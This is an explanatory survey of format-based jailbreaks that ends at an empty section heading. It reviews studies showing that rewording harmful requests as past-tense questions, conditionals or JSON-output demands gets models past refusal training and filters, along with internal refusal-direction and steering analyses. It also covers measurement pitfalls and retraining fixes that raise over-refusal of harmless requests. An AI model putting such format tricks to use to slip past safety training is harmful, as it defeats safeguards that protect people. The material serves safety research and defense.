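# Pattern hijacking: jailbreaks that exploit the format of an input, and why language models comply

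## What format-based attacks are and why they might work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to withhold. Many jailbreaks change the content of a request by adding an excuse, a fictional setting or a claim of authority. Pattern hijacking keeps the content and changes the format: the request's grammar, layout, markup or speaker labels, or the structure that the answer must have. The attacker picks a format that the model has learned to follow and that safety filters do not flag.

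The same request can be written in different formats. Someone with limescale in a kettle can write a command ("Explain how to descale a kettle"), a question ("How do people descale a kettle?") or a half-completed form, with "kettle" and "limescale" filled in and blanks left for materials and steps. All three ask for the same advice, and a chat model will usually give it. But the model works by continuing text, and continuing a form with blanks is very different from continuing a question. If the request were for something dangerous, the developer would want the model to refuse it in every format. Pattern hijacking exploits the cases where the refusal depends on the format.

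"Pattern hijacking" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers classify these attacks under "structured response", "style injection", "prefix injection" and several broader headings, and rarely study them as one family.

### How developers build a chat model, and where filters sit

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any kind of text, including recipes, tax forms, source code and forum arguments. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow instructions, using examples of requests paired with good answers. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, typically by rewarding the responses that human or AI raters prefer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos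 et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic kept two kinds of data separate at this stage. Some crowdworkers picked the most helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and ranked the responses. Both kinds of preference data cover a much narrower range than the pretraining text.

Refusals have their own format. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which aims to reduce needless refusals, gives rules for rewriting safety-training responses so that each opens with a short statement of refusal and then gives a reason at least two sentences long. Other developers may use different rules, but a model trained on such examples learns to refuse in a few sentences of prose at the start of an answer, and some formats have no place for prose there.

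A company can put filters around the model, using separate programs or models. An input filter checks the request before the model reads it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies these checks as detection, separate from protective measures such as safety prompts and training on the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the model).

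A format-based attack may get past a filter that doesn't recognise the request, perhaps because the filter looks for phrasings that the format avoids. A filter that handles more formats would fix this. The model may also recognise the request as harmful and comply anyway. In that case, it already has the information it needs to refuse, and the fault lies in how that information affects its answer. A third, less clear possibility is that the model understands the request well enough to answer it, but its safety training has no effect on how it handles that kind of input.

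### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most explanations of why a safety-trained model complies go back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two hypotheses.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. If the user asks for an answer with a cheerful opening, instruction-following favours writing that opening, and a refusal is then a very improbable continuation. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can read and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

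The two ideas lead to different predictions about format. If objectives compete, an attack should work when a refusal fits badly inside the format, even a perfectly familiar one, and should fail once the format is loosened so that a refusal fits again. If generalisation is mismatched, an attack should work when its format was rare in safety training, even if the format leaves plenty of room to refuse. Training the model on refusals in that format should then stop the attack, and the attack should fail on a model too weak to read the format.

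Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful prompts adapted from the developers' own red-teaming, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of prompts (7 of 32) when told to begin with an eager opening, and to 6% (2 of 32) when the dictated opening was a plain greeting. Forbidding the usual vocabulary of refusal worked on 25% of prompts (8 of 32), and inverting those rules worked on none. Both results favour competing objectives, though the counts are small. The most informative test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable run of letters and digits. When requests and answers were encoded this way, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the input.

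The results on output format are harder to attribute to one cause. Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, worked on 34% of prompts with GPT-4 and 9% with Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% for the unmodified prompts. Wei and colleagues discuss demands about style under competing objectives, because a polished refusal no longer fits the requested style, but they list JSON output under mismatched generalisation, because safety training may never have covered it. Both readings are reasonable, and we can't choose between them from a success rate alone. That requires an ablation, which reruns the attack with one feature changed and the rest held fixed.

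These numbers are dated, since the models are from spring 2023. The experimenters had no access to the models' internals or training data, and called their own confirmation indirect. The two hypotheses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, are still in use. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that also process images, uses them to explain why jailbreaks succeed. Peláez-González and colleagues keep both and add a third, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training included harmful examples but too few to withstand small perturbations. The difference between thin coverage and no coverage looks like a matter of degree. They also say that the specific reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually,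 on the theory that the combination falls outside what safety training covered. But combining attacks also places more demands on the answer, so a success would not rule out competing objectives.

Narrow coverage is easy to find in test sets, at least. JBB-Behaviors, a common benchmark, contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. *Mood Matters* (2026) points out that all 200 are commands, then rewords them.

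In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. They called this safety-capability parity. They also argued that scale alone would not achieve it, because a bigger model learns to follow more formats, all of which safety training then has to cover.

### Looking for refusal inside the model

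A model may comply with a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm or despite having detected it, and its output alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers examine activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. If the probe can sort new requests into harmful and harmless using only the activations, then the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's response changes.

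Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made one. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The difference defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and each activation can have a large or small component along it. In 13 open-weight chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this component sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests too. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

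This is causal evidence, which a probe alone does not provide. The researchers described the work as an existence proof and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also left open what the direction represents, since it could encode something like "danger" as easily as "refuse".

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines a string of nonsense characters that makes a small model, Qwen 1.8B, answer harmful requests. With the string attached, activations at the end of the prompt had about as small a component along the refusal direction as they do for harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. Because the analysis covers only one model and one string, it shows one way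 an attack can work but is weak evidence of how often attacks work that way.

Later studies complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. A result from Zhao and colleagues (2025), described in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, matters more for format. They separated a harmfulness direction, extracted at the request itself, from a refusal direction, extracted just after it, where the chat template (the fixed layout around each turn) adds its own tokens. In some models and under some attacks, researchers have measured the internal signal of harm persisting while a jailbreak suppresses refusal, so a model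 can recognise harm and still comply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same tools to format, measuring how closely a model's activations line up with the refusal direction when questions require a multiple-choice answer.

### Where published taxonomies put these attacks

Most jailbreak taxonomies don't sort attacks by format, so format-based attacks are scattered across their categories. *JailMeter* (2026) borrows a scheme of five types (manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn) that depends largely on how someone produced the attack, so the same format could fall under several. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families and none for format. It might place a format attack under "goal-conflicting attacks" or "encoding and obfuscation", depending on who classified it. The closest category in *SoK* (2026), a systematic review that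 sorts by mechanism, is "flaw-based" attacks, which exploit weaknesses of particular models such as gaps in their pretraining data. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) argues that earlier schemes mostly capture surface form or generation method and neglect the attacker's intent. One scheme it criticises, by Yu and colleagues, has a category called "Structured Response", drawn from 448 handwritten prompts.

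The scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues is more useful for explaining why models comply, because it sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit. But as with JSON, an attack can fit two categories until someone runs the ablation.

Pattern hijacking differs from attacks that use optimised suffixes, such as the nonsense string that worked on Qwen. An algorithm produces these suffixes by searching for tokens that make the model more likely to comply, and Liao and colleagues put optimised attacks in a separate class. The suffixes are usually gibberish, which gives a filter something unusual to look for. Pattern hijacking uses readable formats, such as questionnaires and configuration files, that also appear in legitimate traffic every day.

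Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "Persuasion & Deception" and "Prefix Injection" as different attack types, and *Guarding the Guardrails* also gives persuasion its own family. Paraphrasing distinguishes persuasion from format attacks quite well. A persuasive jailbreak reworded as a plain command keeps its argument, while a format attack reworded the same way is reduced to the bare request, which the model would probably refuse. Real attacks often combine techniques. The most successful single method that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 was a combination, which worked on 94% of prompts.

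### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading because it counts requests, not attempts. Models sample their answers with some randomness, so an attacker who fails can try again. ASR@k counts a request as a success if any of k attempts gets a harmful answer, so ASR@10 allows ten attempts.

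An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on whether a paper counts each try separately or counts the attack as successful if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 15% and ten tries, that is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A paper could therefore accurately report either 15% or about 80% for the same attack on the same model.

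The formula assumes that every request is equally vulnerable, but some are more vulnerable than others. If half of the requests succeed 30% of the time and the other half never do, the average for a single try is still 15%, but ASR@10 is about 49%, because retrying doesn't help with the second half. Reliably converting a published ASR into an ASR@10, or the reverse, therefore requires the results for each request.

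Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons of jailbreaks that don't account for differences such as the number of tries. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an established one scored 31%, but the new attack had 392 sampled answers per request and the established one had a single answer. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. In their own test, they sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. This repetition alone scored 83%, while the best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a somewhat different judge. Part of the 83% is due to prompts that were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

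Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful, and with thousands of answers they nearly always use software to do it. The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that such a judge reported much higher ASRs than judges built on language models, and that its agreement with them was between 0.07 and 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrase-matching is a particularly bad choice for format-based attacks because, if the answer format leaves no place for an apology, the judge will count the answer as a success even when it is of no use to the attacker.

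Judges built on language models do better, though how much better is disputed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. But the labels covered only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. Accuracy over all outputs would be higher, because this sample left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The result still casts doubt on published ASRs, which are based on these positive verdicts. It matters most for attacks that rely on many tries, since each try gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a useless attack would get an ASR of 63% with 100 independent tries per request. In one comparison in the paper, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

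Other checks give mixed results. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, ASRs from two recent judges differed by about 30% on two of the models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports closer totals, with people marking 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o marking 150. Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers, but an error of 14 in 300 would not overturn a large effect.

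When a study compares formats, the main worry is that the judge's errors vary with the format. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as the true rate times the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, plus the remainder times the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards false alarms on one system and towards misses on the other. Differences in format could easily have the same effect. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an answer could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by as much as 24 percentage points. A study that compares a question with a command, or prose with JSON, therefore has to show that its judge misses harmful answers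 and wrongly flags harmless ones at the same rates in both formats before it can attribute the whole difference to the model.

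## Grammatical form: requests that are not phrased as commands

Grammar is about the simplest part of a request's format to change, and people often vary it without trying to get past a safeguard. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors into questions about how people did these things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request on each of eight models, and counted a success if any rewording got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the original requests and 88% of the reworded ones, and a single attempt was enough for 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%. A judge built on Llama-3 70B counted fewer successes, 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude, so it is clearer that the effect exists than how large it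 is.

Questions about the future worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that safety training might include more examples of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models might treat questions about history as more innocent. Results from OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer, give some support to the second explanation. In successful attacks, the summary of o1's reasoning included a remark that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered because the question was historical. The input filters around o1 blocked 78% of present-tense requests and 27% of past-tense ones.

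In the same study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals. The requests covered half of the 100 behaviours, and the other half were used for testing. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the ASR fell from 74% to 0%, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But the model's refusal rate on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 22%, and it reached 61% when refusals made up 30% of the mix.

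The rewording turned a present-tense command into a past-tense question, so the results can't show how much of the effect comes from the tense and how much from no longer giving a command.

### Eight versions of each request

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues separated these changes in *Mood Matters* by using Llama 3.3 70B to reword each of the 200 commands in JBB-Behaviors in seven ways. Four versions are questions, in the present, past, future and passive. The other three are an indirect statement, a conditional that makes the request hypothetical, and a nominalised version that replaces the verb with a noun ("the descaling of a kettle" for "descale a kettle").

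They sent the harmful prompts to 16 open-weight chat models, two sizes from each of eight families, and measured ASR@10. The conditional form had the highest ASR@10 in every model, exceeding commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). This gap was wider in the larger model in three of the families, so bigger models were not reliably safer. Changing a command into a present-tense question raised the ASR, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further, so both changes contribute to the success of the past-tense attack.

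The conditional result also counts against one explanation for the weaker future-tense attack, that safety training covered hypothetical requests especially well. If it had, conditionals should have been among the safer forms.

Picking the worst of seven rewordings will produce some gap by chance alone. Klerings and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the prompts 10,000 times and choosing the worst form afresh each time, and the gap remained in every model. All 16 models also share the same worst form, which is at least as strong evidence that the gap is real, since chance would have made different forms the worst in different models.

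Allowing ten tries makes the gap look larger than a casual user would find it. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model that the study examines closely, the gap is 60 points with ten tries and 24 points with a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

The judge was WildGuard, an open classifier, and an answer counted only if WildGuard labelled it both compliant and harmful. It agreed with human labels on 92% of 120 answers, or 0.83 after correction for chance. In nine of the ten disagreements, it recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance, so the published rates may be slightly low. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of refusals, measured weaker agreement for the same judge, 0.61, on a much larger set of human labels. Both figures pool different styles of prompt, so WildGuard could still err more often on answers to conditionals.

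*SORRY-Bench* also contains evidence that questions do not weaken refusal. The researchers reworded its 440 harmful commands as questions and tested them on eight models. Six models complied less with the questions, by between 1 and 13 points, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B complied 2 points more. Part of the difference from the earlier evidence may be due to counting one answer per request instead of ten. The type of question may also matter, because the paper's example asks the model directly for help and is still effectively a command. The evidence that plain questions weaken refusal is therefore mixed, but it is stronger for past-tense questions and conditionals, which *SORRY-Bench* did not test.

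### Probing for harm in each form

A model might answer a harmful conditional because its activations no longer carry the information that the request is harmful. To check, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on commands and tested it on the other forms. They averaged a model's activations over all the tokens of a prompt, then computed one mean for harmful commands and one for harmless commands. Each new prompt got a score at every layer:

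score = similarity to the harmful mean − similarity to the harmless mean

Similarity here is the cosine, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The probe classified a prompt as harmful if its average score over all layers was zero or higher. It was right about 70% of the time both on commands it had not seen and on every other form, even where attack success varied widely.

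Klerings and colleagues conclude that harm recognition is intact and that something else must stop the refusal. Their probe is weak evidence for this, because it is wrong three times in ten when guessing would be wrong five times in ten. The task is hard, since the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones. But the probe's errors could be concentrated in the requests that the model answered, and an average over all prompts wouldn't show this. The probe may also respond partly to vocabulary, which stays the same when the grammar changes.

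Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who devised this kind of probe, ran a more direct check in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined harmful instructions that three models had accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the activations mostly lay closer to those for refused harmful instructions than to those for accepted harmless ones. They also gave models harmless instructions followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. This is better evidence that a model can comply with a request it represents as harmful. However, the jailbreaks in the study used optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, so the result may not apply to changes in grammatical form.

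### Steering a feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues then looked for what connects grammar to refusal in Gemma-2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any input. Many features correspond to something a person can name, and a language model labels each one.

The researchers searched the first five layers by calculating how much strengthening each feature would increase the model's activation along the refusal direction. They discarded features that were equally active on commands and conditionals in a separate collection of ordinary sentences. From the top 50 in each layer, they picked those whose labels mentioned grammar or phrasing. They tested these by steering, which means adding the feature to the activations or subtracting it from them while the model reads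 the prompt. The label of the feature with the strongest effect describes imperative verbs and expressions of command.

Across the seven rewordings, Gemma-2 2B had given harmful answers to 97 prompts. Amplifying this feature made it refuse all 97. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strength, produced refusals in 18% of cases on average. Amplification also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless prompts it had answered, depending on their form. Suppressing the feature had a much weaker effect. The model had refused all 100 harmful commands, and with the feature suppressed it stopped refusing 23 of them but gave harmful answers to only 8.

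*Mood Matters* interprets this to mean that the model refuses when a request is both harmful and phrased as a command. Command form alone is not enough to cause refusal. In three larger models, the refusal rate for 60 everyday commands was 1% or less, compared with 10% to 35% for the harmless but suspicious-looking commands in JBB-Behaviors.

A threshold fits the numbers better than a strict conjunction. A strict conjunction would make command form necessary for refusal, as the paper's conclusion suggests, but Gemma-2 2B refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals when it gave one answer to each. Suppose instead that harm and command form each add to a total, and the model refuses when the total is high enough. It would then refuse a blatantly harmful request in any grammatical form, but a less obvious one only if it were phrased as a command. This would explain why suppressing the feature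 rarely produces harmful answers, and why amplifying it makes the model refuse many harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers' phrase, a "soft AND-gate", allows for something like this.

The comparison with random features is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the command feature partly because strengthening it should increase refusal, so it was likely to increase refusal more than features chosen at random. A stricter control would use features that promote refusal just as strongly but are unrelated to grammar.

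It is also unclear whether the feature is purely grammatical. Two features whose labels describe phrases starting with "how to" turned 91% and 96% of the harmful answers into refusals, and "how to" appears in questions as well as commands. All these features might respond to requests for instructions, which would be more about meaning than syntax. The automatic labels, which Klerings and colleagues warn are coarse, can't settle this. Similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B produced refusals in 97% and 98% of cases, so the effect of steering is not limited to one small model. However, a steered refusal is not necessarily a judgement about harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that different steering directions led to different kinds of refusal, some citing danger and others inability or an unclear request.

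In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the past-tense failure in other components, the attention heads, which move information between tokens. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared requests that succeeded only in the past tense with requests that the model refused in both tenses, and identified heads associated with the successes. Switching these heads off reduced the ASR of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The largest reduction was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 42% to 29%. The heads therefore contribute to the failure, but most of it remains when they are switched off.

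### Commands in the training data

Models may link refusal with commands because commands are so common in their post-training data. Klerings and colleagues examined this data for Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3, three model families whose developers publish it, and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up between 59% and 87%, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. The active voice accounted for 96% to 97%.

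Some of this imbalance comes from deliberate choices. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early open dataset for safety training by using GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers into instructions. A few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the training data, made LLaMA models considerably safer. Adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

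The link between these counts and refusal is indirect, since most post-training data has nothing to do with safety. In the safety data for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, commands and questions are more evenly balanced, yet models from both families still comply more with rewordings. Klerings and colleagues think the surplus of commands in the rest of the data outweighs this balance. Another possible explanation is that the safety data contains almost no conditionals, which the count would not show because it covers only commands and questions.

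The timing does fit an origin in post-training. Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 models already show the gap after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages widen the gap for some grammatical forms and narrow it for others.

### Retraining with varied safety examples

To test the data explanation, Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the base model, which had no instruction tuning. All three used a sample of the Tulu-3 fine-tuning data. One had no safety examples. Another had safety examples phrased as commands, at 1% of the data, and the third had the same kind of examples reworded into a variety of forms. The ASR@10 for each version was:

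| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Varied safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

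Safety examples phrased as commands stopped harmful answers to commands entirely but barely affected conditionals. Examples with varied phrasing reduced the attack success rate for conditionals from 85% to 8%. Since the model versions share a base model and differ only in their safety examples, this is good evidence that the form of those examples affects which requests a model refuses. The result also supports mismatched generalisation over competing objectives as the explanation, because a conditional leaves as much room for a refusal as a command does.

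Retraining lowered the worst rate across all eight forms from 85% to 23%. The abstract of *Mood Matters* reports a fall to 8%, but that is the rate for conditionals, which were no longer the worst case after retraining. Plain commands were, with a rate that rose from 0% to 23%. The overall improvement is still large, but the model got worse at handling the form that people use most. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the varied set contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the training data kept training the model to obey them. If so, adding varied examples without removing the original commands might avoid the trade-off, though they did not test this.

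Although statements are not commands, training on commands alone reduced the ASR of statements from 27% to 5%, and Gemma-2 2B refused 98 of 100 harmful statements. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements both express harmful intent more explicitly than the other forms. If this explains the results for statements, it could also explain part of the difference between commands and conditionals, and syntax would then account for less of the effect.

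The retrained models scored about the same on tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and instruction-following. Those tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests, which other remedies have increased. Park and colleagues trained models to refuse past-tense requests while temporarily rescaling the attention heads they had identified. This reduced the ASR in Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 8%, but refusals on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 29% to 67%. Ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusals lowered the ASR to 3%, but the model refused 80% of the harmless prompts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same fine-tuning eliminated successful past-tense attacks, but the model then refused nearly all of the harmless prompts.

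### Whether the reworded request is the same request

When fine-tuned with no safety examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 38% of commands and 90% of conditionals. Adding safety examples phrased as commands widened this gap from 52 points to 85, so those examples can't have created all of it. The base model may have picked up some habit of refusing commands from its pretraining text, or the other fine-tuning data may have had an effect.

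The reworded requests may also ask for something slightly different. Many prompts in JBB-Behaviors tell the model to write something specific, such as a blog post. A past-tense question or a hypothetical can easily turn this into a request for information about such posts, which may be easier to answer and less useful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw signs of this. Their attack worked best when a request called for general knowledge and sometimes worked less well when it called for a specific piece of writing. Some of o1's supposedly harmful answers gave generic advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

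Klerings and colleagues told the rewording model to preserve the meaning and checked samples by hand for correct grammar. A stronger check would have people rate the intent of each reworded prompt without seeing the answers. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) show how much such a check can matter in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They made 1,836 altered versions of harmful prompts and sent them to two recent closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original and complied with the altered version. Human reviewers confirmed that the prompt kept its harmful intent and the model complied in only 19 of these cases (6%).

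That rate doesn't carry over to *Mood Matters*, which used a different judge and different rewordings. Moshood and colleagues also didn't set out to compare grammatical forms, so their result doesn't establish how either closed model handles conditionals. *Mood Matters* tested only English prompts, on 16 open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Other languages mark commands and hypotheticals differently, some by changing the verb itself, and a model trained mainly on English commands could behave quite differently in those languages.

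## Sentence templates that models associate with a subject area

The grammatical forms in *Mood Matters*, such as conditionals, can be used for any subject. Some narrower sentence patterns occur mostly with one subject in a model's training data, so a model could learn to associate the pattern with that subject. If training examples on that subject never contain refusals, an attacker might avoid a refusal by phrasing a harmful request in the same pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn such associations and whether they weaken refusal.

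They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. "When was Rome founded?" has the same template but asks for something else. A domain is a subject area or a type of task, such as geography or summarising news. A template has a spurious correlation with a domain when it is far more frequent there than in the data overall:

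P(template | domain) ≫ P(template)

The correlation is a problem only when the model relies on the template instead of the words. For example, a model might answer "France" to a question about Parisian food because the question has the same structure as questions about countries.

### Five versions of one question

Suppose a model has learned to answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?". Shaib and colleagues call this wording the exact setting and change it in four ways. The synonym setting ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?") keeps the template and the meaning, so "France" is still right. The paraphrase setting ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?") keeps the meaning but changes the template. The antonym setting ("Where is Paris undefined?") keeps the template but not the meaning, and the disfluent setting ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?") fills the template with random words. A model that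 answers "France" in either of the last two settings can't be getting the answer from the sentence's meaning.

A model might also answer "France" every time because it has memorised that Paris goes with France. To rule this out, the researchers put the same two names into a template from another domain. If the model was relying on the original template rather than the memorised pair, it should stop answering "France".

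The settings also help distinguish between possible explanations. If the model has memorised a prompt, only the exact wording should work. If it has linked particular words to a domain, synonyms should work too, but antonyms and random words should fail. If it relies on the template, all four versions that share the template should score high, and scores should drop when the template is different.

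### Training the association into a model

For a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each example paired a subject with an object, such as Paris with France, and the model had to supply the object. The facts covered 17 relations, including country, genre and place of birth, and each relation had its own template. The sentences stated only that the subject and object were associated, so that no word like "located" would reveal the relation.

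Each table cell shows the accuracy with the relation's own template, followed by the accuracy with a template from another relation.

| Setting | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
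| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy fell by 37 to 54 points in the exact, synonym and antonym settings when the template came from another relation. The largest model did no better than the smallest on the exact wording. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction tuning showed similar drops, so post-training did not cause or fix the problem.

Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment, that was true when antonyms replaced the original words, but with random words the models were right less than 30% of the time. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, random words would have worked as well as the exact wording, so the models must also have used something about the words themselves. Antonyms might work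 because they tend to occur in the same contexts as the words they replace. One of the antonym sentences even keeps the original meaning by accident, because it says that two things "lack a superficial detachment", a double negative.

The neutral sentences are also a problem because they never name the relation, so the model has little besides the form of the sentence to indicate which fact to supply. When OLMo-2-7B was given Catalonia in a template it had learned for "instance of", it answered "province". The scoring counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" is a reasonable answer if the template signals "instance of". The experiment shows convincingly that models learn which relation a sentence pattern usually expresses, but it probably exaggerates how often they would answer incorrectly when the wording makes the question clear.

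### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned, using prompts from FlanV2, an instruction dataset built by fitting examples into a fixed set of prompt wordings. When the task was to label the sentiment of short posts, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% in domain to 36% across domains, OLMo-2-7B's from 85% to 48%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 100% to 44%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both settings. It scored 84% in domain and 81% across domains on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers interpret these scores as a sign that it had memorised the answers.

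These drops are hard to interpret because of how the researchers decided what counted as in domain. They couldn't see which templates were in each model's training data, so they used its answers. If a model answered an item correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4, those templates were in domain for that item, and templates 3 and 5 were cross-domain. They then compared the two groups using synonyms and the other rewordings. But changing a few words in a prompt is likely to leave a right answer right and a wrong answer wrong. Some gap would therefore appear for any model that does worse on certain phrasings than others, even if it had never associated a template with a domain.

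The samples also look small. On the sentiment task, GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores are all multiples of 1/8 and its four cross-domain scores are all multiples of 1/9, which suggests that each score comes from a handful of prompts.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because OLMo-2-7B is the only model they could confirm had trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models.

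### Adding a template to harmful requests

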